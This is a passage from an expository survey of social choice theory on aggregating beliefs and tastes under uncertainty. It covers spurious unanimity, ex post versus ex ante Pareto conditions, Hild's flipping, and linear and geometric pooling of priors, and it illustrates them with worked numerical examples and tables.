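| Ann's utility from g | 20 | −10 |
| Bob's utility from g | −10 | 20 |

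Ann values g at 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8, and Bob also values it at 8. Both prefer g, but Ann prefers it because she thinks state 1 is more likely, and Bob because he thinks state 2 is. Under g, Bob loses in state 1 and Ann loses in state 2.

This is spurious unanimity, but it does no harm here. With Ann's prior, Bob's expected utility from g would be 2, so he would still gain. The same is true of Ann with Bob's prior. Both gain under any shared probability for state 1 between 1/3 and 2/3. With equal weights, an ex post society also chooses g, because the total is 10 in either state.

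If the loss is 25 instead of 10, Ann and Bob still both prefer g, but the agreement is much harder to defend.

| | Ann and Bob, Ann's prior | Ann and Bob, Bob's prior | Total in either state |
|---|---|---|---|
| g with a loss of 10 | 8 and 2 | 2 and 8 | 10 |
| g with a loss of 25 | 2 and −7 | −7 and 2 | −5 |

If either Ann or Bob is right about the probabilities, the other's expected loss is 7. No shared prior could make both want g, since Ann wants it only if the probability of state 1 is above 5/9, and Bob only if it is below 4/9. An ex post society with equal weights rejects g whatever its prior.

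In *Spurious unanimity and the Pareto principle* (2005, first presented in 1997), Mongin argues that such agreements have no authority even when they happen to recommend the right act. Society needs a reason to rank one act above another. In his view a bare preference is not a reason, so society has to look at the reasons behind people's preferences. If those reasons conflict, the agreement gives society no reason to choose the act or to reject it.

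Mongin gives the example of a poor country, L, with old crafts and a gentle kind of farming, across a river from a fast-growing neighbour. An international organisation will pay for a bridge if the people of L want one. Some want it because they expect foreign goods and techniques to replace a way of life they consider backward. The rest want it because they expect a little more convenience and no threat to a way of life they value. Mongin thinks the organisation should not base its case for the bridge on their agreement.

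Such cases are easy to produce. Suppose one act gives outcome c if event E occurs and c′ otherwise, and a second act does the reverse. A person's expected gain from choosing the first is

[p(E) − p(not E)] × [u(c) − u(c′)].

If Ann thinks E more likely than not and prefers c to c′, both factors are positive. If Bob thinks E less likely than not and prefers c′ to c, both are negative, so their product is also positive. Mongin shows that in Savage's framework there are infinitely many such pairs of acts whenever two people have different priors and rank two outcomes in opposite orders. He and Pivato believe that every proof of the impossibility theorem must use a spurious agreement. Some economists have therefore tried to restrict the Pareto principle to exclude these agreements instead of abandoning it for uncertain acts.

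Mongin's argument from reasons does not depend on society being Bayesian, but it threatens the part of the Pareto principle that the ex post approach keeps. In a second version of the bridge story, everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Both groups favor the bridge, but one wants the first result and tolerates the second, while the other does the reverse. Their reasons conflict although nobody is uncertain. Mongin accepts that this agreement is spurious too. A defender of the ex post approach therefore needs a reason to treat disagreements about facts differently from disagreements about values.

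### Sovereignty over values

In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin gives a reason not to apply the Pareto principle to all preferences between acts. The principle is attractive because people are sovereign over their own values, so society should take those values as given. They have no such authority over facts, because evidence and logic can show a factual judgment to be wrong, and society should examine such judgments before relying on them. Preferences between acts nearly always depend on both values and factual judgments, so respecting them all would give people authority over facts as well.

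For instance, suppose everyone wants to win a prize and gives event E a probability below one half. Everyone then prefers betting against E to betting on it. A Bayesian society that follows this preference must also give E a probability below one half, whatever the evidence.

An urn example shows how badly this can fail. One in ten balls in the urn is white, and the rest are black. Ann and Bob each draw a ball in private and put it back. E is the event that they draw an even number of white balls (zero or two). Someone who has drawn a white ball gives E a probability of 0.1, since the other ball would have to be white too, and someone who has drawn a black ball gives it 0.9. If both report 0.1 to an observer, both must have drawn white balls, so the observer should be certain of E even though Ann and Bob each consider it unlikely.

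The observer can overrule Ann and Bob because their two reports together contain more information than either of them has. Most governments are in a weaker position. People can be wrong about facts, but this does not show that an official is less likely to be wrong. Where the official has no better evidence and people's choices put only themselves at risk, the charge of paternalism from the previous section still largely applies.

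The approach also requires more information than its critics or supporters usually mention. A society that adds up expected utilities only needs to know how people value acts, but an ex post society has to know their tastes separately from their beliefs. If Mongin's insurer could learn only that all the experts preferred one policy to another, he could not tell whether their agreement was genuine or spurious. If he can elicit probabilities, he can estimate each expert's prior and utilities, combine the priors into one prior and the utilities into one utility function, and use the results to rank the policies. Hylland and Zeckhauser studied this kind of separate aggregation. It requires no dictator if society does not have to follow every unanimous preference between acts.

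If tastes depend on the state, the insurer also needs the experts' hypothetical preferences, and so faces all the difficulties of that method. People's preferences between acts are still useful because an observer can infer from them what those people have seen, as the urn example shows.

### Hammond's defence

Hammond supported the ex post criterion. According to Mongin and Pivato, his argument relied on society's dynamic consistency and on a proof that connects this property with the axioms of expected utility. A society is dynamically consistent if it still wants to carry out its original plan after learning part of what it was uncertain about.

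An ex post society has this property because it values a plan at

Σ over events E of p0(E) × (expected utility of the plan given E),

where the events divide up everything that might happen. Replacing what the plan prescribes in one event with something better raises the total, so the best plan already prescribes the best act in each event. As long as society updates its prior by conditioning on what it learns, it has no reason to change course.

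A society that follows Ann and Bob's shared preference can lack this property. One example is a town that adopts the version of g with a loss of 25 but goes back to equal weights after its survey. It then wants to cancel as soon as it learns the state, whichever state that is.

But shifting the weights solves this problem too. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 in state 1, for example, g is worth 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 25 = 2, and society sticks to it. Hammond's conclusion also requires the premise that once the state is known, how much someone counts should not depend on whether they expected it. Many people will find this premise plausible, especially when the losers were badly informed rather than reckless, but it is an ethical one that consistency does not require.

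### Factual beliefs in judgments about outcomes

The ex post approach depends on separating facts cleanly from values, and Broome and Mongin both doubt that judgments about outcomes are purely one or the other. People think a hole in the ozone layer is bad because of what they believe about radiation and disease. Mongin remarks that a large fortune is worth less to someone who knows they will die tomorrow. If Ann ranks a pool above a library because she believes swimming prevents heart attacks, a society that defers to her ranking of outcomes also defers to her medical opinion.

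The natural reply is to describe outcomes more fully. Instead of "a pool", society could ask Ann about "a pool and fewer heart attacks" and "a pool and no change in heart attacks", and judge for itself how likely each is. This works for any particular belief that someone points out, but the process may never reach outcomes that people judge by their values alone. For example, people value fewer heart attacks partly because of what they expect to do with the extra years.

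Mongin grants that this leaves the ex post approach on shaky foundations. He still considers it better founded than the ex ante approach, which he thinks is simply flawed, because the same argument applies to some judgments about outcomes but to nearly all comparisons of uncertain acts. His comparison of the two approaches would be enough if describing outcomes more fully brought society steadily closer to the right answer.

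### Flipping

In *Flipping and ex post aggregation*, Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse (2003) consider a group of Bayesians who analyse a decision in increasing detail. Each member's preferences between the original acts stay the same, but the group's ex post ranking of those acts can reverse, and may keep reversing as they add detail.

Hild (2001), in *The Instability of Robust Aggregation*, illustrates such a process with directors deciding whether to build a factory in Europe. At first they consider only "build" and "don't build". Then they distinguish between building when the euro rises against the dollar and building when it does not, and later they ask how much it rises. A director's utility for an outcome in one model becomes an expected utility in the next, which depends on that director's beliefs. A more detailed model refines an earlier one, in Hild's sense, if it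 leaves everyone's probabilities for the old states and expected utilities for the old acts unchanged.

The version of g with a loss of 25 produces the effect. Suppose g is a contract, and society starts with a coarse description that treats "the contract is signed" as a single outcome. Ann and Bob each value that outcome at 2, so the total is 4, compared with 0 for g′, and society signs.

Now suppose society takes into account that the result of signing depends on the state. It then evaluates two outcomes, "signed, in state 1" and "signed, in state 2". Ann values them at 20 and −25, and Bob values them at −25 and 20. The total is −5 in each state, so society refuses to sign.

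Then someone points out that the result also depends on another event, F. In either state, Ann gives F a probability of 0.4 and Bob gives it 0.6.

| | State 1, F | State 1, not F | State 2, F | State 2, not F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's utility | 50 | 0 | 5 | −45 |
| Bob's utility | −45 | 5 | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

These numbers fit everything Ann and Bob said before. In state 1, for example, Ann expects 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 0 = 20, and Bob expects 0.6 × (−45) + 0.4 × 5 = −25. But the total is now 5 in all four cases, so society signs after all, whatever probabilities it assigns to the states and to F.

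The new detail acts like a bet. Compared with the 20 she expected in state 1, Ann gains 30 if F occurs and loses 20 if it does not. Bob loses 20 if F occurs and gains 30 if it does not. Each person's change averages to zero under their own prior, but the two changes add up to 10 either way. Another event they disagree about could lower every total by 10, and a further one could raise it again. Society's preference would keep reversing for as long as they found new events to disagree about, although Ann and Bob would both prefer g throughout.

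In *Stable Aggregation of Preferences*, Hild finds that every ex post rule satisfying a Pareto condition is unstable in this way. If the group's choice between two acts also depends only on how people evaluate those two acts, the reversals form an infinite series. Ex ante rules that meet this last condition are stable, because they use only people's expected utilities, which refinement leaves unchanged. Hild finds the same instability in Levi's proposal to count every combination of one person's beliefs with another's tastes. *The Instability of Ex Post and Robust Aggregation without State-Consequence Separation* (Hild 2017) proves these results without Savage's separation of states from outcomes.

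One reply is that society was right to change its mind, and that it flipped because it lacked information, not because it was inconsistent. At the first stage it valued "signed" at 2 for each person, but those numbers rested on Ann's and Bob's conflicting beliefs about the state, which an ex post society should not have accepted. If it had known about the four cases from the start and used its own probabilities throughout, it would have reached the same answer at every level of description. With a probability of one half for state 1 and for F, signing is worth (50 + 0 + 5 − 45)/4 = 2.5 to Ann and the same to Bob, a total of 5. The two-state description also gives 5 if society calculates the value of each state from its own beliefs about F.

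This seems right, but it assumes that there is a final description, or at least one beyond which further detail stops mattering. Hild's infinite series shows that the theory doesn't guarantee one. In practice, such a description is more likely to exist. When society takes account of F, the value it assigns to a person's prospects changes by the gap between its probability for F and that person's, multiplied by the difference F makes to them. For Ann in state 1 this is 0.1 × 50 = 5. When people roughly agree about the remaining details, or the details matter little, society can stop adding detail. It is less clear that society can stop when people disagree about everything down to the smallest detail.

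A defender can also question the value of the ex ante approach's stability. That approach favours g at every stage because it ignores Ann's and Bob's reasons for wanting it. Mongin and Pivato nevertheless take flipping seriously enough to suggest that if the ex ante principle prevails, "despite its shortcomings", it will be because there is no genuine ex post alternative.

### Whose probabilities?

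Even when the description of the outcomes is settled, someone has to choose p0. The choice makes no difference for the version of g with a loss of 25, described by the two states. But suppose an act h gives both Ann and Bob 10 in state 1 and −10 in state 2. Ann values it at 2 and Bob at −2. They agree completely about the outcomes, but society should choose h only if p0 gives state 1 a probability above one half, so whoever chooses p0 determines the decision.

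Mongin observes that the ex post school offers very little guidance on this. At best it recommends that society use all relevant information, which is sensible but vague. Averaging people's priors is the obvious way to be more definite. Here it gives a probability of 0.5, which leaves society indifferent, but in the urn example it would have assigned a probability of 0.1 to an event that was certain.

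Pivato and Tchouante suggest that different ways of combining beliefs suit different contexts. If so, perhaps a theory of social welfare should leave p0 open, so that statisticians and scientists can work out how to form it. For example, a town could ask surveyors with a good record whether the ground is firm or marshy before anyone knows which building their answer will favour.

A defender can add that Savage's theory does not tell an individual which prior to have either, and few people count this as an objection to its account of individual rationality. But Ann's prior determines only her own choices, whereas using p0 can mean overriding the choices everyone would make. Two officials could accept the ex post approach, weigh Ann and Bob equally, study the same survey and still disagree about whether to choose h.

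## Counting unanimity only where beliefs agree

The ex post approach lets society set aside its members' beliefs but does not specify what prior it should use instead. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) narrowed the choice by restoring part of the ex ante Pareto principle. Opposed beliefs can produce a spurious agreement about an act only if people disagree about how likely its outcomes are. If everyone gives each outcome the same probability, society has as much reason to follow the agreement as in Harsanyi's original theorem.

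### A Pareto condition for agreed probabilities

The restricted Pareto condition applies only to acts for which everyone gives the same probability to each possible result. If every individual is indifferent between two such acts, society must be indifferent too. Suppose Ann gives firm ground a probability of 0.8 and Bob gives it 0.4, but both think a coin is fair. The condition then covers the act "pool if heads, hall if tails" but not "pool if firm, hall if marshy".

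Gilboa and colleagues assume that everyone, including society, ranks acts by subjective expected utility. They proved that the condition holds exactly when

u0 = a1u1 + ... + anun + b and p0 = c1p1 + ... + cnpn,

where c1, ..., cn add up to 1. The two sets of weights are separate, so a town could count everyone's tastes equally and still give a soil surveyor most of the weight in its beliefs. Hylland and Zeckhauser had found this kind of separate aggregation impossible, without a dictator, under the full Pareto principle.

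The formula for tastes is Harsanyi's theorem applied to the qualifying acts. The formula for beliefs is more surprising, because the condition applies only where nobody disagrees about probabilities. The proof of the belief formula starts with events to which everyone gives probability one half. If society gave such an event a higher probability, it would prefer winning a prize if the event happens to winning the same prize if it doesn't. Every individual is indifferent between these two bets, so the condition requires society to be indifferent too, which means it must also give the event probability one half.

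Next, suppose Ann and Bob each consider events E and F equally likely, but society thinks E more likely. By Lyapunov's theorem, there is an event G whose probability, for each of them and for society, is halfway between the probabilities of E and "not F". That probability is one half for Ann and Bob but more than one half for society, which the first step rules out. Society's probability for an event therefore depends only on the probabilities Ann and Bob give it. Applying Lyapunov's theorem again shows that this dependence is linear, so society's probability is a weighted sum of theirs. The weights add up to 1 because everyone gives the certain event a probability of 1.

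Lyapunov's theorem requires nonatomic priors, meaning that one can always divide an event with positive probability into less probable parts. If the only two states were "firm" and "marshy", Ann and Bob would agree only about events that are certain or impossible, so only constant acts would qualify and the condition would not constrain society's beliefs. With nonatomic priors there are always enough agreed events, however much people disagree about other events. For example, Ann and Bob both give "firm and heads, or marshy and tails" a probability of one half.

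The theorem allows negative weights. With weights of 1.375 on Ann's prior and −0.375 on Bob's, society would give firm ground a probability of 0.95, higher than either of theirs. Requiring society to follow strict preferences between qualifying acts would not prevent this, because any weights that add up to 1 preserve the probabilities on which Ann and Bob agree. To prevent it, society must also meet a further condition, such as considering one event at least as likely as another whenever everyone does. Gilboa and colleagues note that such conditions, from Harsanyi's and Mongin's work, are easy to add to their framework.

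### Why the result is not a sum of expected utilities

Harsanyi's formula for society's utility holds for outcomes here, but not for all acts. When society averages priors as well as tastes, it also applies Ann's beliefs to Bob's tastes and Bob's beliefs to Ann's. With equal weights, it values "pool if firm, hall if marshy" at 1.12, while Ann's and Bob's own values add up to 1.34. The two calculations agree for "pool if heads, hall if tails", where Ann's 0.8 and Bob's 0.35 add up to 1.15 and society's value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.3 = 1.15.

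Society can therefore overrule unanimous preferences between acts that do not qualify. If it gives the gentlemen's tastes equal weight, it values the duel at −2 whatever its prior, although both want to fight. Gilboa and colleagues argue only that society should not use the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel, not that the duel should not take place.

They also had a political reason to look for a possibility theorem. If nobody could aggregate everyone's preferences, a president elected by a narrow majority might feel excused from representing the rest of the country. Their result removes that excuse, but by itself it still allows a dictatorship, in which one person gets all the weight.

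### Agreement that rests on different information

People can give an event the same probability for different reasons. Mongin and Pivato show how both averaging priors and the restricted Pareto condition go wrong when this happens. In their example, Ann and Bob start with the same prior over three states. Ann then learns that the state is 1 or 2, and Bob learns that it is 2 or 3. They have the same tastes and can choose between acts g and g′.

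| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prior | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Ann's revised prior | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Bob's revised prior | 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Utility of g, for both | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Utility of g′, for both | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Ann's and Bob's combined information rules out every state except state 2. But each gives state 2 a probability of about 0.04, so any weighted average of their priors does too. Both value g at 96 and g′ at 4. They agree on the probability of every result of both acts, so the acts qualify, and a society that follows unanimous preferences between qualifying acts must choose g. In state 2, g yields 0 and g′ yields 100.

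Ann and Bob could avoid this by telling each other what they have learned. Both would then choose g′, and the condition would give the right answer. But even if they don't talk, society already knows what each has learned, and the condition requires it to disregard that information. Pivato and Tchouante point out that anyone who knows people's priors well enough to apply the condition can see that Ann has ruled out state 3 and Bob state 1.

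New information also changes which acts qualify. In a similar example by Pivato and Tchouante, two people and a social observer first give an event probabilities of 1/8, 1/10 and 1/6. Each then learns something different, and all three arrive at 1/4. Acts that depend on the event now qualify, although any two of the three could conclude that the event is certain by pooling what they have learned.

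Dietrich describes a broader version of the problem that can arise even if no one has learned anything. Suppose everyone in Britain believes that leaving the European Union would harm the economy. Some believe it because they think the government's advisers said so and were right, others because they think the advisers denied it and were wrong. The restricted condition still counts this as agreement because it requires only that people's probabilities match, regardless of how they arrived at them.

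### Other restrictions

Later authors changed which agreements society must follow. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (Alon and Gayer 2016) and *Preference Aggregation with a Robust Pareto Criterion* (Li 2022) let society have a set of priors even though each member has only one. Pivato and Tchouante separate tastes from beliefs, and Dietrich adds a requirement about learning. In all these proposals, society's utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, so the proposals differ mainly in the beliefs they assign to society.

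| | When society must follow an agreement | Society's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Gilboa and colleagues | Everyone gives the acts' results the same probabilities | A weighted average of individual priors |
| Alon and Gayer | As above, or everyone agrees which of two events is likelier | A set of weighted averages |
| Li | Everyone's tastes favour one act under all reasonable priors, compared with the other act under at least one | The set of all reasonable priors |
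| Pivato and Tchouante | The acts depend on details so fine that people's probabilities almost coincide | Unrestricted |
| Dietrich | Everyone has the same prior about everything | A weighted geometric average |

### A society with several priors

Alon and Gayer reason that when people disagree about probabilities, society faces ambiguity even if none of its members does, so they give society maxmin preferences. One of their two Pareto conditions is close to that of Gilboa and colleagues. The other requires society to find a bet on E at least as good as a bet on F if everyone considers E at least as likely as F and agrees which prize is better. Both conditions hold exactly when society's utility function is a weighted average of individual ones and its set of priors contains only weighted averages of individual priors.

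Society's probabilities for firm ground can then cover any range between Bob's 0.4 and Ann's 0.8, or be a single number such as 0.6. Alon and Gayer also consider a third condition, that if even one person would rather bet on an event with an agreed probability than on some other event, society must too. Society's range must then run from 0.4 to 0.8. A bet on firm ground is worth 0.4 to society and a bet on marsh is worth 0.2, so society prefers a bet on a fair coin to either.

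Giving society several priors does not solve the problem of private information. Every average of Ann's and Bob's revised priors gives state 2 a probability of about 0.04, so a maxmin society still values g at 96 and g′ at 4.

Li replaces all three conditions with one. A planner starts with a set of reasonable priors, which might be all the weighted averages of individual priors. Act f beats act g if the set contains a prior π′ such that everyone's expected utility from f, under every prior in the set, is higher than their expected utility from g under π′. The planner uses each person's tastes but ignores who holds which prior. If society has maxmin preferences and the reasonable priors are all the weighted averages of finitely many nonatomic priors, society respects this criterion exactly when its utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, with no negative weights, and its set of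 priors is the full reasonable set.

Li's criterion is stronger than the condition of Gilboa and colleagues, which only lets society disregard the gentlemen's agreement to duel. The first gentleman puts his probability of winning at 0.85, and the second puts the first's probability at 0.15, so the reasonable priors include 0.5. Under that prior each expects 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −2 from the duel. Peace gives both of them 0 under every prior, so Li's criterion requires society to forbid the duel whatever weights it uses.

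But the criterion also makes society very cautious when nobody's tastes conflict. Suppose 99 people give event E a probability of 0.9 and one person gives it 0.1. One act gives everybody a utility of 1 if E occurs and 0 otherwise, and another gives everybody 0.11 for certain. The first act is worth 0.1 under the dissenter's prior, so society must choose the second, although the other 99 people expect about eight times as much from the first. Alon and Gayer's third condition leads to the same choice, but their first two do not, since they allow society a smaller set of priors.

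Alon and Gayer's three conditions and Li's criterion lead to the same society in either paper's framework, but they can lead to different results when there are few states. Li gives an example with three states in which the only event to which everyone assigns the same positive probability is the certain one. Alon and Gayer's conditions then apply to so few acts that a society can satisfy them and still violate the belief-free criterion.

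### Separating tastes from beliefs

Pivato and Tchouante object to deriving society's beliefs and its tastes from the same condition. They see no reason why one theorem should settle both the ethical question of how much each person's interests should count and the factual question of what to believe about the soil. Their solution uses "almost-objective uncertainty", an idea that goes back to Henri Poincaré's explanation of why people who disagree about how a roulette wheel works still agree about the odds.

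Suppose the sea will rise by between 0 and 1 metre. Ann thinks larger rises more likely, with a probability density of 2s at a rise of s metres, and Bob thinks smaller rises more likely, with a density of 2(1 − s). They disagree sharply about whether the rise will exceed half a metre, but much less about its later decimal digits.

| Event | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| The rise is more than 0.5 metres | 0.75 | 0.25 |
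| The first decimal digit is even | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| The second decimal digit is even | 0.495 | 0.505 |
| The third decimal digit is even | 0.4995 | 0.5005 |

The probabilities approach one half for both, as they would for anyone with a continuous density. Pivato and Tchouante consider sequences of acts whose results depend on finer and finer details of this kind. They require that if everyone eventually prefers the acts in one sequence to those in another, by a margin that does not shrink to zero, society must not eventually have the opposite preference. They proved that society satisfies this requirement exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of individuals' utility functions with no negative weights. The proof assumes that people's tastes agree about at least one pair of lotteries, along with some technical conditions.

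The requirement does not constrain society's prior. As the details become finer, each person's expected utility approaches what it would be in a lottery with known odds, and the effect of their beliefs and private information disappears. If Ann learns that the sea will rise by more than half a metre, she still gives each later digit almost the same chance of being even. Different information therefore can't create the false agreement that defeats the restricted Pareto condition.

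A second condition concerns only beliefs. It applies to acts with only two possible outcomes, when everyone, including society, ranks those outcomes in the same order. If everyone finds one such act at least as good as another, so must society. When people have single nonatomic priors, society satisfies this condition exactly when its prior is a weighted average of theirs with nonnegative weights. The condition does not affect how society weighs their tastes. Acts g and g′ both yield either 100 or 0, so the condition applies to them and leads to the wrong choice in that example. A society can reject this condition and keep the one about tastes, but the condition of Gilboa and colleagues does not allow the two to be separated.

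The drawback is that, as under the ex post approach, society gets no guidance about what to believe, so citizens' agreements don't settle whose probabilities to use.

Pivato and Tchouante also consider a simpler way to free society's beliefs. The restricted Pareto condition would apply only if society also gave the acts' results the agreed probabilities. This handles Ann and Bob's choice between g and g′, because a society that has worked out that the state is 2 no longer shares their probabilities. It fails in the example with the observer, because the observer has only part of the information and arrives at 1/4 like everyone else.

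### Linear and geometric pooling

Dietrich also objects that a society that averages priors will not learn as a Bayesian should. His version of the duel has three states: the first gentleman is stronger, the second is stronger, or the second has a better weapon. The first gentleman wins only if he is stronger. Everyone then learns that the second does not have a better weapon.

| | First is stronger | Second is stronger | Second has a better weapon |
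|---|---|---|---|
| First gentleman | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Second gentleman | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Linear average | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Geometric average | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.37 |

Society can update its old average, which gives the first gentleman a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83 of being the stronger. Or it can let the gentlemen update, to 0.94 and 0.50, and then average the results, which gives 0.72. In this version the second gentleman does not mind dying, so society's utility is 0.5 if the first wins and −2 if the second wins. Society's expected utility from the duel is 0.08 at the first probability and −0.19 at the second, so the order of updating and averaging changes its decision.

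The two answers differ because the first gentleman gave the remaining states a total probability of 0.9, and the second gave them only 0.3. To get the same answer either way, society would have to change its belief weights from 1/2 each to 3/4 and 1/4, in proportion to those numbers. But it is impossible to tell from the gentlemen's new priors alone what they used to believe. Dietrich notes that if the weights depend only on people's current preferences, linear pooling cannot be consistent with updating in general unless one person dictates society's beliefs.

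Geometric pooling multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. Society's prior is

p0(s) = k × p1(s)^c1 × ... × pn(s)^cn,

where the weights are not negative and add up to 1, and k makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ratio of society's probabilities for two states then depends only on the corresponding ratios for each person. Learning that some other state is impossible does not change these ratios, so it makes no difference whether society pools or updates first. In the duel, both methods give the first gentleman a probability of 0.80 of being the stronger.

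Dietrich proved that society's beliefs must be a geometric average of individual beliefs, and its utility function a weighted sum of individual utility functions, if three conditions hold. Society must update as a Bayesian when everyone learns the same thing, its preferences must depend continuously on individual preferences, and it must be indifferent between two options whenever everyone is indifferent between them and has the same prior about everything. The proof assumes that there are at least three states, including one that nobody rules out. The third condition is a weaker Pareto condition than that of Gilboa and colleagues, because it doesn't apply when people agree on some events and disagree on others. It therefore avoids the Brexit problem, where people agree about the economy but not about the advisers.

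Geometric pooling also solves the problem of private information in Mongin and Pivato's example. Bob gives state 1 a probability of 0 and Ann gives state 3 a probability of 0, so the product of their probabilities is 0 for both states, and society is certain of state 2. But this also gives everyone a veto. If Bob ruled out state 1 by mistake, society would rule it out too, however much evidence everyone else had for it.

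Another drawback of geometric pooling is that its results depend on how society describes the states. In the soil-test example, Ann's result raised her probability from 0.5 to 0.8 and Bob's lowered his from 0.5 to 0.4, while the correct probability given both results was about 0.73. If the only states are "firm" and "marshy", geometric pooling with equal weights gives odds of √(4 × 2/3), or a probability of about 0.62. If the states also specify what each test shows, Ann and Bob each rule out the results they know did not occur, and geometric pooling gives the correct 0.73. Linear pooling gives 0.6 under either description, which is too low.

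Dietrich accepts that this kind of stability is the main argument for linear pooling. He replies that the argument assumes people's probabilities stay the same when the states are described in more detail, whereas in practice new possibilities often lead people to revise what they thought about the old ones. He also conjectures that if society had to both satisfy the restricted Pareto condition and update consistently, one person would have to dictate its beliefs, though not its tastes.

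### When people are averse to ambiguity

Gajdos and colleagues object that Gilboa and colleagues' solution depends on assuming that each person has a single prior, and that limiting the Pareto principle to shared beliefs "has no bite" when people have maxmin preferences. Under Gajdos and colleagues' theorem, aggregation is impossible even if everyone has the same set of priors. In the prize example, Ann and Bob have the same range of probabilities for E, so a condition limited to shared beliefs still applies to the acts that cause the conflict.

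Gajdos and colleagues conclude that when the impossibility returns, so does the political worry. A ruling party could again argue that there is no reasonable way to represent everyone, and its opponents could no longer reply that the Pareto principle had counted unanimity among people with conflicting beliefs.

The objection is decisive if "the same beliefs" means the same set of priors. Pivato and Tchouante use a stricter definition, under which an event qualifies only if every prior in every person's set gives it the same probability. If each set consists of all weighted averages of finitely many nonatomic priors, and society has a single prior, the restricted Pareto condition again makes society's utility a weighted sum of individual utilities, even when people are averse to ambiguity. Heads on a coin that everyone considers fair would qualify, but E would not. Society would therefore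 no longer have to follow Ann and Bob when they both prefer a lottery that sometimes wastes the prize.

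## Following only agreement that holds under every prior a person entertains

Limiting the Pareto principle to events with agreed probabilities makes aggregation possible under ambiguity, but society then follows few agreements about events less regular than a coin toss. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, instead limit which preferences count. Society must follow a shared preference between any two acts if each person would keep that preference under every prior they entertain.

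### Unambiguous preferences

Suppose person i has a utility function ui and a closed, convex set of priors Pi. The person unambiguously prefers f to g if

Σs p(s)ui(f(s)) ≥ Σs p(s)ui(g(s)) for every p in Pi.

This is Bewley's ranking. It satisfies all the axioms of subjective expected utility except completeness, though it is complete for constant acts, where beliefs don't matter. Someone with a single prior has only unambiguous preferences.

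A person may have only the unambiguous ranking, or may rank every pair of acts, for example by maxmin expected utility, and hold some of those preferences more firmly than others. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014), in *Aggregating Tastes, Beliefs, and Attitudes under Uncertainty*, an earlier version of the work, use a test to identify the firm ones. A preference for f over g is unambiguous if it still holds when both acts are mixed, in any proportion, with any third act. A preference that comes from hedging fails this test, because mixing with some third act will give g the same hedge.

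In the earlier prize example, Ann and Bob have maxmin preferences and the probability range 0.3 to 0.7 for E. Both prefer the lottery c, which gives each a 40% chance of the prize, to act f, which gives the prize to Ann if E occurs and to Bob otherwise. Mixing f half-and-half with the act that gives the prize to Bob if E occurs and to Ann otherwise gives each of them a chance of exactly 0.5. Mixing c with that act in the same way is worth only 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35 to each. Ann and Bob both prefer the mixture with f to the mixture with c, so neither person's preference for c over f was unambiguous.

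### The intersection theorem

The new condition is called unambiguous Pareto dominance: if everyone unambiguously prefers f to g, so must society. Society has a Bewley ranking of its own, with a utility function u0 and a set of priors P0. Danan and colleagues assume finitely many states and independent tastes. They prove that the condition holds exactly when

u0 = θ1u1 + ... + θnun + γ,

with no negative weights and at least one positive weight, and every prior in P0 belongs to the set Pi of each person whose weight is positive.

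Such a society satisfies the condition because everyone with positive weight shares all of society's priors. If everyone unambiguously prefers f to g, then under each of those priors, f gives each of these people at least as much expected utility as g. The weighted sum of their expected utilities is therefore at least as high for f as for g.

The converse uses Mongin's equation once for each prior in society's set. For any such prior p0, the proof finds one prior pi in each person's set such that, leaving out constants,

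p0(s)u0 = θ1p1(s)u1 + ... + θnpn(s)un

in every state. When tastes are independent, this is possible only if pi = p0 for everyone with a positive weight. So p0 was in all their sets to begin with.

Nakamura's shorter proof constructs an act that matters to only one person. Suppose Ann's probabilities for E run from 0.2 to 0.5, society's set includes 0.6, and only Ann cares about a certain prize. Under all her priors, a bet against E wins the prize with probability at least 0.5, so she unambiguously prefers it to a lottery with a 45% chance of the prize. Everyone else is indifferent. But at 0.6 the bet wins with probability only 0.4, so society can share Ann's preference only if it drops that prior or gives her no weight.

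### Overlapping and separate ranges

With only two states, each set of priors is a range of probabilities for E, and the theorem reduces to comparing ranges.

| Ann's range | Bob's range | Society's range if both count | If only Ann counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.5 | 0.4–0.7 | Within 0.4–0.5 | Within 0.2–0.5 |
| 0.1–0.3 | 0.5–0.7 | None | Within 0.1–0.3 |

In the first case Ann and Bob disagree, but society can give them any positive weights. It can use the whole range from 0.4 to 0.5 or a single probability inside it. One common prior would be enough, so if Bob's range started at 0.5, society would have to use exactly 0.5 but could still choose any positive weights.

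Society ends up with more precise beliefs than either member. This makes sense if Ann and Bob have different pieces of sound evidence, each of which rules out some probabilities. It makes less sense if the two ranges are rough guesses, since the overlap of two guesses isn't especially likely to contain the truth.

In the second case the ranges don't meet, and either Ann or Bob must get a weight of zero. To see why, suppose a "split plan" gives Ann a 90% chance of the prize if E does not occur and Bob a 90% chance if it does. A fixed lottery gives Ann a 58% chance and Bob a 42% chance.

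| | Split plan | Fixed lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's chance of winning | 0.63 to 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Bob's chance of winning | 0.45 to 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Society, equal weights | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Ann and Bob both prefer the split plan to the lottery under every prior they consider possible. But the split plan wastes the prize one time in ten, so a society that weights them equally prefers the lottery whatever it believes about E. Their agreement is the ordinary spurious unanimity of people with different beliefs, and allowing those beliefs to be imprecise has not removed it.

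For larger groups, a common prior between every two people isn't enough to give everyone positive weight. Suppose there are three states, and Ann is sure only that the first won't occur, Bob only that the second won't, and Carol only that the third won't. Ann and Bob both entertain the prior that makes the third state certain, and each of the other pairs shares a prior in the same way. No prior is shared by all three, so at least one of them must get zero weight.

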